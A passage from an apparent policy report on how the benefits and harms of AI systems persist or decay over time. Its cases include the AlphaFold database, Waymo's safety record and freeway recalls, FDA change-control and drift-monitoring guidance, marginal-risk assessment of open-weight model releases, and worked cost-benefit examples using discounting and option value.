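
In 2021, DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) opened a free database of AlphaFold's predictions. According to thevergetoday, it began with 98% of human proteins and grew the next year to more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every known protein. It now holds 241 million, or about 960 for every structure in the experimental archive. EMBL reports that more than three million people in over 190 countries have used it. That figure counts everyone who has ever used the database, so we can't tell from it whether use is rising or falling.

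The relation between a hospital model's inputs and the outcome it predicts can change when doctors adopt a new guideline. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid chain, and the laws of physics fix that relation. Publishing a prediction also doesn't change the protein, whereas fraudsters change their methods once a model blocks them. Evolution does alter proteins, quickly in viruses, but a mutated protein is a new case for AlphaFold and doesn't make the old prediction wrong.

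An incorrect prediction lasts just as long. It goes uncorrected until someone does an experiment or runs a better model, and a biologist who relies on it in the meantime may waste months of work.

The *AlphaFold Database release notes* from EMBL-EBI, the EMBL institute that runs the database, give a rough measure of how well its contents have lasted. They compare version 6, from October 2025, with version 4, from October 2022. Of the 214.7 million entries in version 4, 175.1 million (82%) were unchanged in version 6, 276,539 had changed, and 39.3 million were gone. The update matched the database to UniProt, a public catalogue of protein sequences, so most of the missing entries had presumably left that catalogue. These counts reflect changes in the catalogue and don't measure whether the predictions were right.

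The update also added 65.7 million proteins, so a biologist still using a copy from 2022 would lack about 27% of the current entries. Nearly everything correct in the old copy would still be correct, but the copy would cover a shrinking share of the proteins people study.

### The upkeep that a protein database needs

Somebody has to pay for the servers that host the protein structures, and EMBL-EBI and DeepMind renewed their partnership in October 2025. If both withdrew, anyone with a copy could put them back online, as others kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 available after Runway deleted it.

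The catalogue of sequences also needs correcting, because biologists sometimes find that they recorded a chain wrongly. The AlphaFold database does not update automatically when they fix an error, according to Clinical Laboratory International, so St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis built a service called AlphaSync to keep the structures current. AlphaSync covers 2.6 million proteins from 925 species, but St. Jude says its March 2026 update supplied new or revised structures for only 241 proteins. By contrast, the admission model at the children's hospital in Perth needed complete retraining every month to perform at its best.

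AlphaFold is less accurate when it has few related protein sequences to compare. In *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets*, EMBL-EBI invites specialists to fill such gaps, particularly for organisms with little sequence data. The database has also added isoforms, the different versions of a protein that a cell can make from one gene (Bordin, 2026, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*). This work extends the benefit to more proteins, but the existing predictions would be just as accurate without it.

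Better models may eventually make AlphaFold's existing predictions unnecessary. Its marginal benefit would then shrink, much as the marginal risk of an open-weight language model shrinks when a stronger one appears. Biologists would be no worse off, because they would have the newer structures.

### Proofs about one version of a program

A machine-checked proof is another result that stays correct. Suppose a program looks up entries in a list of 100 and refuses any request for a position above 100. A programmer can write a proof that no input will ever make the program read past the end of the list, a common mistake that attackers exploit. A second program, the proof checker, verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

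Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. For CompCert, a program that translates code into machine instructions, the proofs are eight times as long as the program, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that would have made the property false.

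Each proof covers one version of the code. If a programmer later shortens the list to 50 entries but leaves the limit at 100, the old proof does not apply to the new version. The programmer can find this out immediately by running the checker again, whereas a hospital may take months to notice that a model's predictions have drifted.

The proofs also cover only what they state. One shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error, but only for inputs up to a set size and programs that do one thing at a time. A proof also covers only the version of the code it was written for. If a library changes every month and no one redoes the proof, most users will soon be running unproved code. Cheap AI-written proofs also make it more realistic to redo the proof after every change.

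### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer over the whole distance. There were 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

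The company counts every crash that injured anyone, regardless of fault, using the reports that federal rules require it to file. It calculates the human rate from police records and mileage in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises that rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

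Waymo has a stake in the result, but it publishes the data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed journals. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

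| City | Waymo's analysis: injury crashes | IIHS: all crashes worth reporting to police |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The two columns measure different things, and the institute had little data from Austin. The large gap in San Francisco may also come from Waymo's weighting towards busy districts, where human drivers crash more often.

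The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the institute's study is also limited because driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car. It adds that crashes in which an airbag went off, which don't depend on whether anyone was inside, also fell by 82%. This seems to answer most of the objection.

These results show a large benefit, but it takes a record over time to show that the benefit lasts. An early analysis found 73% fewer injury crashes over about 22 million miles, according to Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*. Waymo's analysis of data up to December 2025 found 82% fewer over 170 million miles. Its analysis up to March, published in June, again found 82% fewer, over 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026).

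Each of these figures covers all the miles since the start, so a recent decline could hide behind years of good results. But Waymo drove more than a third of its total in the first half of 2026. If those 100 million miles had gone much worse than the earlier ones, the overall figure would have fallen. It stayed at 82%, so the recent miles must have been about as safe, compared with human drivers, as the rest. (This is only approximate, because Waymo added Atlanta to the analysis during that time.)

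### Two retreats from the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). Within months its cars had trouble with roadworks, which Waymo described in a filing with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*). On two days in April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where work was under way. According to Waymo, the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

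Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. The recall covered 3,871 cars. For a fleet like this, a recall means the company reports a safety defect to the regulator and corrects it, here with a software update, so no car had to go back to a workshop.

The correction did not stop the incidents. Waymo's next filing lists eight more in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In one well-publicised case, a car tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways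 After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned officers directing traffic by hand at junctions, and Waymo had finished the update for that one on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November Waymo's only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways.

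The freeway incidents don't contradict the 82% figure, which excludes freeways. Waymo also reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, so the incidents wouldn't have appeared in a crash count anyway. This is a weakness of crash counts, because a car may hit a worker even after eleven others have entered closed lanes without hitting anyone.

It is also doubtful whether this was decay. Freeway service was only a few months old when the problems began, so the software may have been weak at roadworks from the start, as the sepsis alert was at detecting sepsis. Still, roadworks are the sort of change that makes upkeep necessary. A lane open on Monday may be full of workers on Tuesday, and a car that relies on what it learned earlier will be wrong about that lane.

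Other updates have had mixed results. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove off while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed. Most of the violations it was examining happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

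### What an operator can do

Waymo owns every car in its fleet, so it can change them without anyone else's permission or cooperation. In June it took Waymo four weeks to go from the freeway restriction to the first software update, and another 13 days to get the update to every driverless car. By contrast, each hospital chose whether to adopt the better sepsis model, and many kept the old one.

The operator can also limit the service while it works on a problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* shows that Waymo changed its operating rules on 20 April 2026, the same day an empty car encountered a flooded road. During the freeway pauses, passengers lost a faster route but could still travel on city streets, and Waymo could restore freeway service once it had a remedy.

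According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials can also use this control by declaring a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. Such an order works because a company can receive it and relay it to all of its cars.

### If the operator stopped paying

If Waymo stopped paying for upkeep and closed its service, the benefit would fall to zero almost at once, so a half-life wouldn't describe the loss. At the end of 2025 the fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. By the company's figures, human drivers would have about 12 more injury crashes a week over the same distance. The real loss would be somewhat smaller, because some of those miles are empty trips between passengers, which people driving their own cars wouldn't make.

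A regulator can end the benefit just as suddenly. Cruise, another driverless taxi company, lost both its permit to carry the public in California and its permit to test without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly. This ended whatever good or harm its cars had been doing there without a driver.

If Waymo instead kept the cars on the road and stopped updating them, the benefit would probably decline unevenly. The software might still recognise pedestrians for years, but its maps would go out of date, and it could fail whenever it met a new road layout or police procedure. Nobody has measured how fast this would happen, and regulators would be unlikely to allow a test. California acted within a week of the incidents in early November.

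Outsiders might struggle to detect a slower decline. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but the other companies don't, so the institute could not calculate their crash rates. Even for Waymo, the institute's researchers had to read crash reports one by one, which their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls unsustainable as the fleets grow.

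### Two ways for a benefit to last

These cases suggest that a benefit can last if the subject stays the same, as a protein does, or if an owner has both the means and the motive to keep up with changes.

A benefit that meets the first condition can continue after its developer is gone. If DeepMind closed tomorrow, the protein structures it predicted would remain correct and people would still have copies, much as a clinic can keep using a saved language model to draft its notes. But most useful predictions are about less stable things, such as patients, customers or traffic.

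The second condition can fail because an operator lacks either the means or the motive to maintain its system. Hospitals have a strong motive to keep their models accurate but often lack the staff. Waymo has the means and, for now, the motive, because it earns money from rides and loses access to roads when its cars behave dangerously. But that motive only loosely matches the public benefit. Waymo's own analysis found that its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, who don't pay fares. If rides in some city lost money, Waymo might leave even if its cars had prevented many pedestrian injuries there.

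## How regulators and developers treat time in their assessments

Waymo has a strong reason to keep its cars up to date, because it loses access to roads when they behave dangerously. Regulators could give the makers of medical AI a similar reason, and they increasingly ask how a product will perform years after it goes on sale. But so far, American rules mostly make it easier for companies to maintain their models and do little to require them to.

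Developers of open-weight models usually ask how much a release would add to the harm people can already do. They can test this only against the tools that exist at the time, so the answer may go out of date while people are still using copies of the model.

### Updates approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of the software that doctors use to diagnose and treat patients. A company must generally get the agency's authorisation before selling such a product, and again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. If every retraining counted as such a change, retraining monthly, which worked well at the children's hospital in Perth, would require 12 applications a year.

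In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets companies agree changes with the FDA in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out how this works for AI. The company lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model on new patients' records, and assesses their benefits and risks. It also writes a protocol that specifies which data it will collect, how it will retrain and test the model, and what results a new version must achieve. The FDA reviews and authorises the plan together with the product.

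To update the model later, the company follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the company records the results, tells users what has changed and releases the update without another application. If the version fails, or the company has to depart from the protocol, the plan doesn't cover the update and the company will probably have to apply again.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that monitors intensive-care patients' heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, but suppose the original version detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most 2 percentage points. The manufacturer can release the retrained version if it raises significantly fewer false alarms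 and detects 89% of emergencies, with enough cases tested to rule out a figure below 88%. If the new version also predicted emergencies, the manufacturer would need a new authorisation to advertise this, because the plan did not cover how to test such predictions.

The manufacturer has to compare each new version with the original one, which prevents small losses from adding up. If it could compare each version with the one before, five retrainings that each lost 2 points would all pass, and detection would fall to 80%.

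In this example, a permitted retraining could go wrong because the alarms change the records the program learns from. As with the sepsis alert, the program could learn to ignore the patients it had been helping. A good protocol would have experts judge whether each alarm was justified, but this makes retraining more expensive.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. It is not binding, and no company has to have a plan. If a company has one and sells a product that departs from it, the FDA can seize the product or ask a court to stop the sales. However, the FDA does not count it as a departure if the company never makes the planned changes. A manufacturer could get permission to retrain its model every six months, leave the model alone for five years and still comply with the plan. It would have to meet general quality and safety rules, but those do not set a retraining schedule.

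### Monitoring after the sale

Someone has to notice that a model is getting worse before anyone can decide to retrain it. In January 2025, the FDA published a 67-page draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives (Al-Faruque, 2025). Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said the guidance covers monitoring after a device is in use because models may drift (MedTech Dive, 2026).

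The draft has moved slowly. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency would publish if it had the resources. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made it a top priority for the next 12 months. Even the final version would only be a recommendation.

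The FDA changed two other guidance documents at the start of 2026, exempting some wellness features and some tools that support doctors' decisions from the device rules. The FDA now has less say over whether anyone maintains those products.

In September 2025, the FDA asked companies, hospitals and the public how they measure drift in the performance of AI devices. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) explains that developers test many of these devices on past records or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asks over what period respondents judge performance, what triggers a closer look, how they respond when a device gets worse and what stops them from monitoring. It also states that it does not propose or make any policy change. The questions are basic, which suggests that the FDA could not yet have written a detailed monitoring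 rule.

On 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, the head of the non-profit ECRI, announced that the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals over time. He gave no timetable or contract value. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part. ECRI also now accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting faulty medical devices. Such reports can reveal a sudden failure, but a nurse is unlikely to notice that a model now misses 15% of cases instead of 10%, so the measurements over time are probably the more valuable part of the work.

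In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about such a device's benefits and risks before it goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Accepting more uncertainty before sale would be reasonable if somebody reliably monitored the devices and could withdraw bad ones, but many hospitals currently lack the staff to do the monitoring.

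The FDA has reasons not to demand more. It describes its change plans as often the least burdensome way for manufacturers to keep improving their products, and it lost AI experts to staff cuts in 2025, although it later reinstated some employees. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. This is a fair point about monitoring too. If a rule made every small hospital employ a data scientist for each model, some hospitals would give up models that still did more good than harm.

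Other regulators are moving in a similar direction. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which national agencies coordinate their rules, finished a document in August 2026 on how its members can adopt change plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Britain's regulator was still working on a framework for generative AI in October, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further by requiring providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for AI in regulated products to as late as August 2028.

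### Marginal risk as a policy

Official assessments of open-weight models have mainly used the idea of marginal risk. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration based its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on this idea. The agency compared open-weight models with hosted models and with older technologies such as internet search. It concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future.

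The agency recommended that the government keep collecting evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance and act if a threshold was crossed. The report is now a historical document, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order under which President Biden had commissioned it. Government testers still do part of the work. For example, the British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 before its developer released the weights. But if a government finds that a threshold has been crossed, it can restrict only later releases.

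There is a good case for assessing marginal risk, the risk a new model adds beyond what is already available. If the model can only do what a dozen free models already do, blocking it would deprive people of its benefits and prevent very little harm. OpenAI used this reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with other models before release. The comparison also makes it harder for critics to blame a model for giving advice that anyone could find in a library.

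Because the baseline moves with each release, the small increases in risk that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about can add up. Suppose each new model raises the expected harm from all available tools by 5%, and developers accept any increase below 10%. After ten releases, the expected harm is 63% higher, though every developer followed the rule. The manufacturer of the FDA's patient monitor avoids this problem because it must compare every version with the original. An equivalent for open-weight models would be a fixed limit on total risk, or a comparison with the tools available in a chosen year.

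A fixed baseline would be harder to apply to AI models than to a patient monitor, because one manufacturer controls all the versions of its monitor, while dozens of companies in different countries release models. If the models' combined risk reached the limit, the next company to release one would bear the whole restriction, even if earlier models had contributed far more of the risk. That company could fairly object that restricting its model would achieve little while the others' models stayed online.

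Developers often compare an open-weight model with hosted ones. This baseline can also mislead, because a hosted model's provider can still intervene after release. Two models that give equally dangerous answers on release day can therefore differ greatly in how much harm people do with them over the next five years.

### A framework that looks past release day

In November 2026, the Chinese AI company Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which deals with some of these problems. The framework still uses marginal risk to decide how much testing a model needs. A model that exceeds the best hosted models should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simple checks. Tse, Galeev and colleagues add that most current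 evaluations fail to compare models systematically with existing tools, so even marginal risk at release is often not properly assessed.

Tse and colleagues also write that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm a model could cause later. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model trained to reason through problems. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get around the model's safeguards, and other people can weaken those safeguards by training the model further. They therefore want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change the model's training data, training methods, design, ability to use tools or release method.

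These triggers mostly concern changes the developer makes. Much of what makes an old model more or less dangerous happens elsewhere, as when computing gets cheaper, someone else builds a better search tool, or hospitals install patches. The framework calls for developers to review periodically whether the combined trend in capabilities should change the threshold for new releases, but it sets no date for retesting each old model under new conditions. Retesting could not bring a released model back, but it could help defenders know what to prepare for and developers see how far off their original estimate was.

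The framework also accounts for society's resilience to harm. A release crosses the threshold when the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the settings in which they use it together create more danger than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues judge resilience at the time of release. This may overstate the danger where defences improve quickly, as they did against EternalBlue, and understate it where a defence later lapses. For example, a company that checks DNA orders today may stop in three years to save money, while the model is still available.

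They recommend stricter limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones with the same abilities, because developers lose control of open-weight models after release. They also recommend considering a staged release, in which approved researchers use the model before the public can download it. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3. Security partners tested the model, then Z.AI offered it as a hosted service, and it published the weights last. Each stage gave Z.AI a chance to change its mind. The released model could still turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks, so staging did not keep dangerous abilities out of the release, but it may have given some defenders a head start.

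The framework is voluntary, and one of the two organisations that wrote it sells AI models and releases their weights. But its reasons for openness, which include outside scrutiny and patients' privacy, are substantial. Developers also have a practical reason to pay less attention to later harm, since they cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence, such as abuse of similar hosted models and modified versions that people post publicly. This evidence would reveal little about a fraudster who works offline, but it would be better than nothing, and few developers now publish it.

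The framework lists benefits as reasons for openness but does not estimate how long each will last. A model's help with a clinic's notes, for example, should last longer than its value for research into the most advanced systems.

### Official rules on discounting and irreversible decisions

Governments have long compared effects that arrive at different times, usually by discounting, which gives less weight to later effects. At a yearly rate r, an effect worth V after t years has a present value of V / (1 + r)^t. Analysts discount both benefits and harms, whether or not they decay.

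The British Treasury's Green Book tells officials how to appraise public spending and policies. Its 2022 edition sets a standard discount rate for future costs and benefits of 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, and lower rates after that. Of the 3.5%, 1.5 percentage points reflect people's preference for having things sooner and the risk of a catastrophe that wipes out the benefits. The other 2 points reflect the expectation that people will be richer and value an extra pound less. The Green Book leaves out those 2 points for effects on health and life, which it discounts at 1.5%. The Treasury reviewed the Green Book in 2025 to simplify it.

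The American equivalent is Circular A-4, which the White House budget office wrote for federal agencies that propose major regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies should show results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. A 2023 revision replaced these with a single rate of 2% for most effects. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to reinstate the 2003 version.

The table shows how much harm worth $1 million would count for today if it occurred in 10 or 30 years.

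| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | In 10 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Circular A-4, 2023 revision | $820,000 | $552,000 |
| 3% | Circular A-4, 2003 version | $744,000 | $412,000 |
| 3.5% | Green Book, standard rate | $709,000 | $356,000 |
| 7% | Circular A-4, 2003 version | $508,000 | $131,000 |

The return to the 2003 version therefore matters for anything whose harms come long after its benefits. At 7%, harm 30 years from now counts for less than a quarter of what it would at 2%. Over ten years the difference is much smaller, and the analyst's guess about how fast the harm fades will probably matter more than the discount rate.

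Under the 2003 circular, agencies should choose a period long enough to include all the important benefits and costs, a rule that would help with persistent harms. For the release of Mirai's source code, that period would have been at least nine years. An analysis that stopped after two would have missed the record attacks of 2025.

Both documents also deal with decisions that are hard to undo. The Green Book recommends real options analysis, a method for valuing flexibility, when officials can expect to learn more later. For example, a council unsure how far the sea will rise might build a low flood wall on foundations strong enough for a higher one. Circular A-4 lets an agency count a benefit from delaying a decision if waiting would reduce uncertainty and some of the costs are irreversible.

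The circular's example of an irreversible cost is a sunk investment, such as equipment that a company buys to comply with a new rule. For costs like these, the argument favours waiting before regulating. Releasing an open-weight model is also irreversible, so the same argument can favour waiting before publishing. An analyst would have to count the value of waiting for both decisions, along with the benefits that people lose during any delay.

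Neither document applies to a company deciding whether to publish a model, so the company can release the weights without estimating the costs and benefits over many years and discounting them. An American agency that wanted to restrict such releases through a major regulation would normally have to do both.

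## Modelling two decay rates in a risk-benefit analysis

Adding up the benefits and harms of a release over many years takes five numbers: the initial benefit, the initial harm, the rate at which each fades, and the discount rate. A release that does more good than harm in its first year can do nearly twice as much harm as good over many years. Maintaining the system, a rival's plans, or the ability to withdraw the release can each reverse the result again.

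As an example with invented figures, suppose a company is deciding whether to publish an open-weight language model that is good at recognising scam messages and equally good at writing them. Banks and phone companies would use it to block scams, which would at first save their customers £2 million a year. Scammers would use it to write more convincing messages, which would at first cost their victims £1 million a year. The benefit halves every two years, because scams change and the model was trained only on old ones, while the harm halves every ten years, because people only slowly become harder to fool.

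### The basic sum

Call the starting benefit B and its decay rate d, the starting harm H and its decay rate h, and the discount rate r. After t years the benefit has shrunk to B × e^(−dt), and discounting multiplies this by e^(−rt). Decay and discounting therefore act in the same way, and their rates add. The total over all future years is:

Present value of the benefits = B / (r + d)

Present value of the harms = H / (r + h)

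The release has a net benefit if B / H is greater than (r + d) / (r + h).

In the example, d is 0.693 / 2, or 34.7% a year, and h is 0.693 / 10, or 6.9%. The discount rate is 3%, compounded continuously like the other two. The table shows the running totals in millions of pounds.

| Period | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 1.67 | 0.95 |
| First 2.5 years | 3.24 | 2.21 |
| First 6.7 years | 4.89 | 4.89 |
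| First 10 years | 5.19 | 6.34 |
| All years | 5.31 | 10.07 |

An assessment after one year would favour the release. After 2.5 years, harm accrues faster than benefit, but the cumulative net benefit stays positive until about 6.7 years. Total harm eventually reaches nearly twice the total benefit. To break even, the model would have to save £3.8 million a year at the start for each £1 million of harm, and it saves only £2 million.

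Discounting lowers the break-even ratio, though less than one might expect. Without discounting, it equals the ratio of the half-lives, which is 5. It falls to 3.8 at a discount rate of 3% and to 3.0 at 7%, the higher of the two official US rates.

### Paying to keep the benefit steady

Now suppose the company retrains the model on new scams every month and publishes the updates, at a cost of m a year. The banks install the updates, but the scammers don't need to because the old version still writes good messages, so the harm stays the same.

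If upkeep holds the benefit at its starting level permanently, the benefit after upkeep costs is worth (B − m) / r. Without upkeep, it is worth B / (r + d). Upkeep is therefore worth paying for when m is less than Bd / (r + d), which is £1.84 million a year in the example. If upkeep costs £0.5 million a year, the benefit after costs is worth 1.5 / 0.03, or £50 million, and the harm is still £10.07 million.

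Upkeep changes the verdict because it stops the benefit from decaying. Without upkeep, each pound of yearly benefit counts for £2.66 in total, because it loses 34.7% a year to decay and 3% to discounting. With upkeep, it counts for £33, because only the 3% discounting remains.

The sum reaches £50 million only if somebody pays for upkeep forever, and about £37 million of it comes after the tenth year. But the benefits would match the harms even if the company paid for upkeep for just under four years and then let the model decay.

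If upkeep costs between £1.70 million and £1.84 million a year, it is worth buying, but the release is still a mistake. Once the model is public, its harm will happen whether or not the company maintains the benefit, so the company does better to pay for upkeep. An analyst who started after the release would approve the spending and could easily miss that the release itself was a loss.

A developer can't avoid upkeep by collecting more data before release. Valavi and colleagues, who measured the seven-year half-life of Reddit posts, also prove that an unlimited supply of old data can be worth no more than a limited amount of fresh data. Adding old data to new can even make a model less accurate.

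### When someone else would release the same thing

Suppose instead that nobody pays for upkeep, but a rival is certain to publish an identical model nine months later. The company's decision then affects only those nine months, because afterwards people have the model either way. The benefit in that time is £1.31 million and the harm is £0.72 million, so releasing the model has a net benefit of £0.59 million. The benefit is larger because most of it comes early, while most of the harm comes late and would now happen whatever the company did.

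This argument is popular with developers and easy to misuse. To justify releasing its own model, the company would have to be about 89% sure that the rival will release too, because it would gain £0.58 million if the rival does and lose £4.76 million if it doesn't.

The argument also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that how far the benefit and the harm have faded depends on the date, not on when the model was released, so that after nine months the world is the same whoever published first. If scammers start to work around the model only when banks begin using it, the benefit starts to fade on release day. If the harm does too, going first only brings the entire net harm forward by nine months, which makes things about £0.1 million worse.

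Usually nobody knows when a substitute will appear. If the chance of one appearing is the same at every moment, the arrival rate, λ, adds to the other rates. The benefit side becomes B / (r + d + λ) and the harm side becomes H / (r + h + λ).

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that λ differs between groups. State agencies and organised criminals may be able to steal a model, copy a hosted one or use a foreign release, while small defenders often can't. The paper's baseline rate is 0.95 a year for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. At those rates, withholding the scam model would delay the banks more than the criminals, and releasing it would add £1.86 million of benefit and £0.95 million of harm.

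Amateurs are the main difficulty for this argument. Few of them could get a substitute, so Commey treats release as giving them nearly all of the new ability and counts the harm they do almost in full. If amateurs did just a tenth of the starting harm in the example, the two sides would be about equal. Commey's rates are assumptions, and each of the paper's four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, comes out best for some values. The useful advice is to estimate how long each group would wait for a substitute.

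### What it is worth to be able to change course

The calculations so far treat the size of the harm as known. When it isn't, a reversible decision is worth more than an otherwise identical irreversible one, and the difference is called option value.

Economists first worked out the value of delaying an irreversible decision by studying land use. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year considered decisions such as whether to build on a natural area. Building destroys the wilderness permanently, but an owner who waits can still build later, after learning what the wilderness is worth. A comparison of average benefits leaves out this advantage of waiting.

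Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in two periods. Let E mean the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a choice between continuing and stopping:

Option value = E[the better of continuing and stopping] − the better of E[continuing] and E[stopping]

The owner chooses after learning the truth in the first term and before learning it in the second. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns the truth can still make the choice they would have made without it.

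In another invented example, with no discounting, a product lasts ten years and brings a benefit of 2 a year. There is a one-in-five chance that it also does harm of 15 a year, and after the first year of use everyone will know whether it does.

If the release is permanent, the benefit is 20 and the average harm is a fifth of 150, or 30, so the release is worth −10. If the company can withdraw the product, it does so after a year in the bad case and loses only 13. The release is then worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 13, or 13.4, on average. The company should therefore host the product but not publish it, even though the product and the odds are the same in both cases.

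Fisher's formula shows where the 13.4 comes from. Over the last nine years, continuing is worth 18 if the product is harmless and −117 if it is harmful, an average of −9, so a company that had to decide in advance would stop and get nothing from those years. If it can decide after the first year instead, it continues only if the product is harmless, which is worth 0.8 × 18, or 14.4, on average. This 14.4 is the option value. The first year is worth −1 on average, because the risk slightly outweighs the benefit, so the total is 13.4.

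If a year of laboratory tests could provide the same information, the company would do even better by waiting, because it would get the full 14.4 without exposing anyone. If only real use can provide it, waiting has no value. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, states more generally that delay is valuable only if the decision is irreversible, the outcome is uncertain and there is a way to learn more.

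The right to withdraw also has to be real. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that an option needs a credible right, a limit on losses and a real decision later. A provider whose largest customers depend on a product may never switch it off. If withdrawal stopped only half of the later harm, the hosted release would be worth −0.1 instead of 13.4. This is a realistic worry because Grok's chatbot still complied with most of the reporters' requests after xAI had announced restrictions.

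Letting option value dominate an analysis would be a mistake. The OECD chapter found few attempts to measure it. One study, on tropical forests in Costa Rica, concluded that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. For most AI releases, better estimates of B and H would probably help more than a refined treatment of option value.

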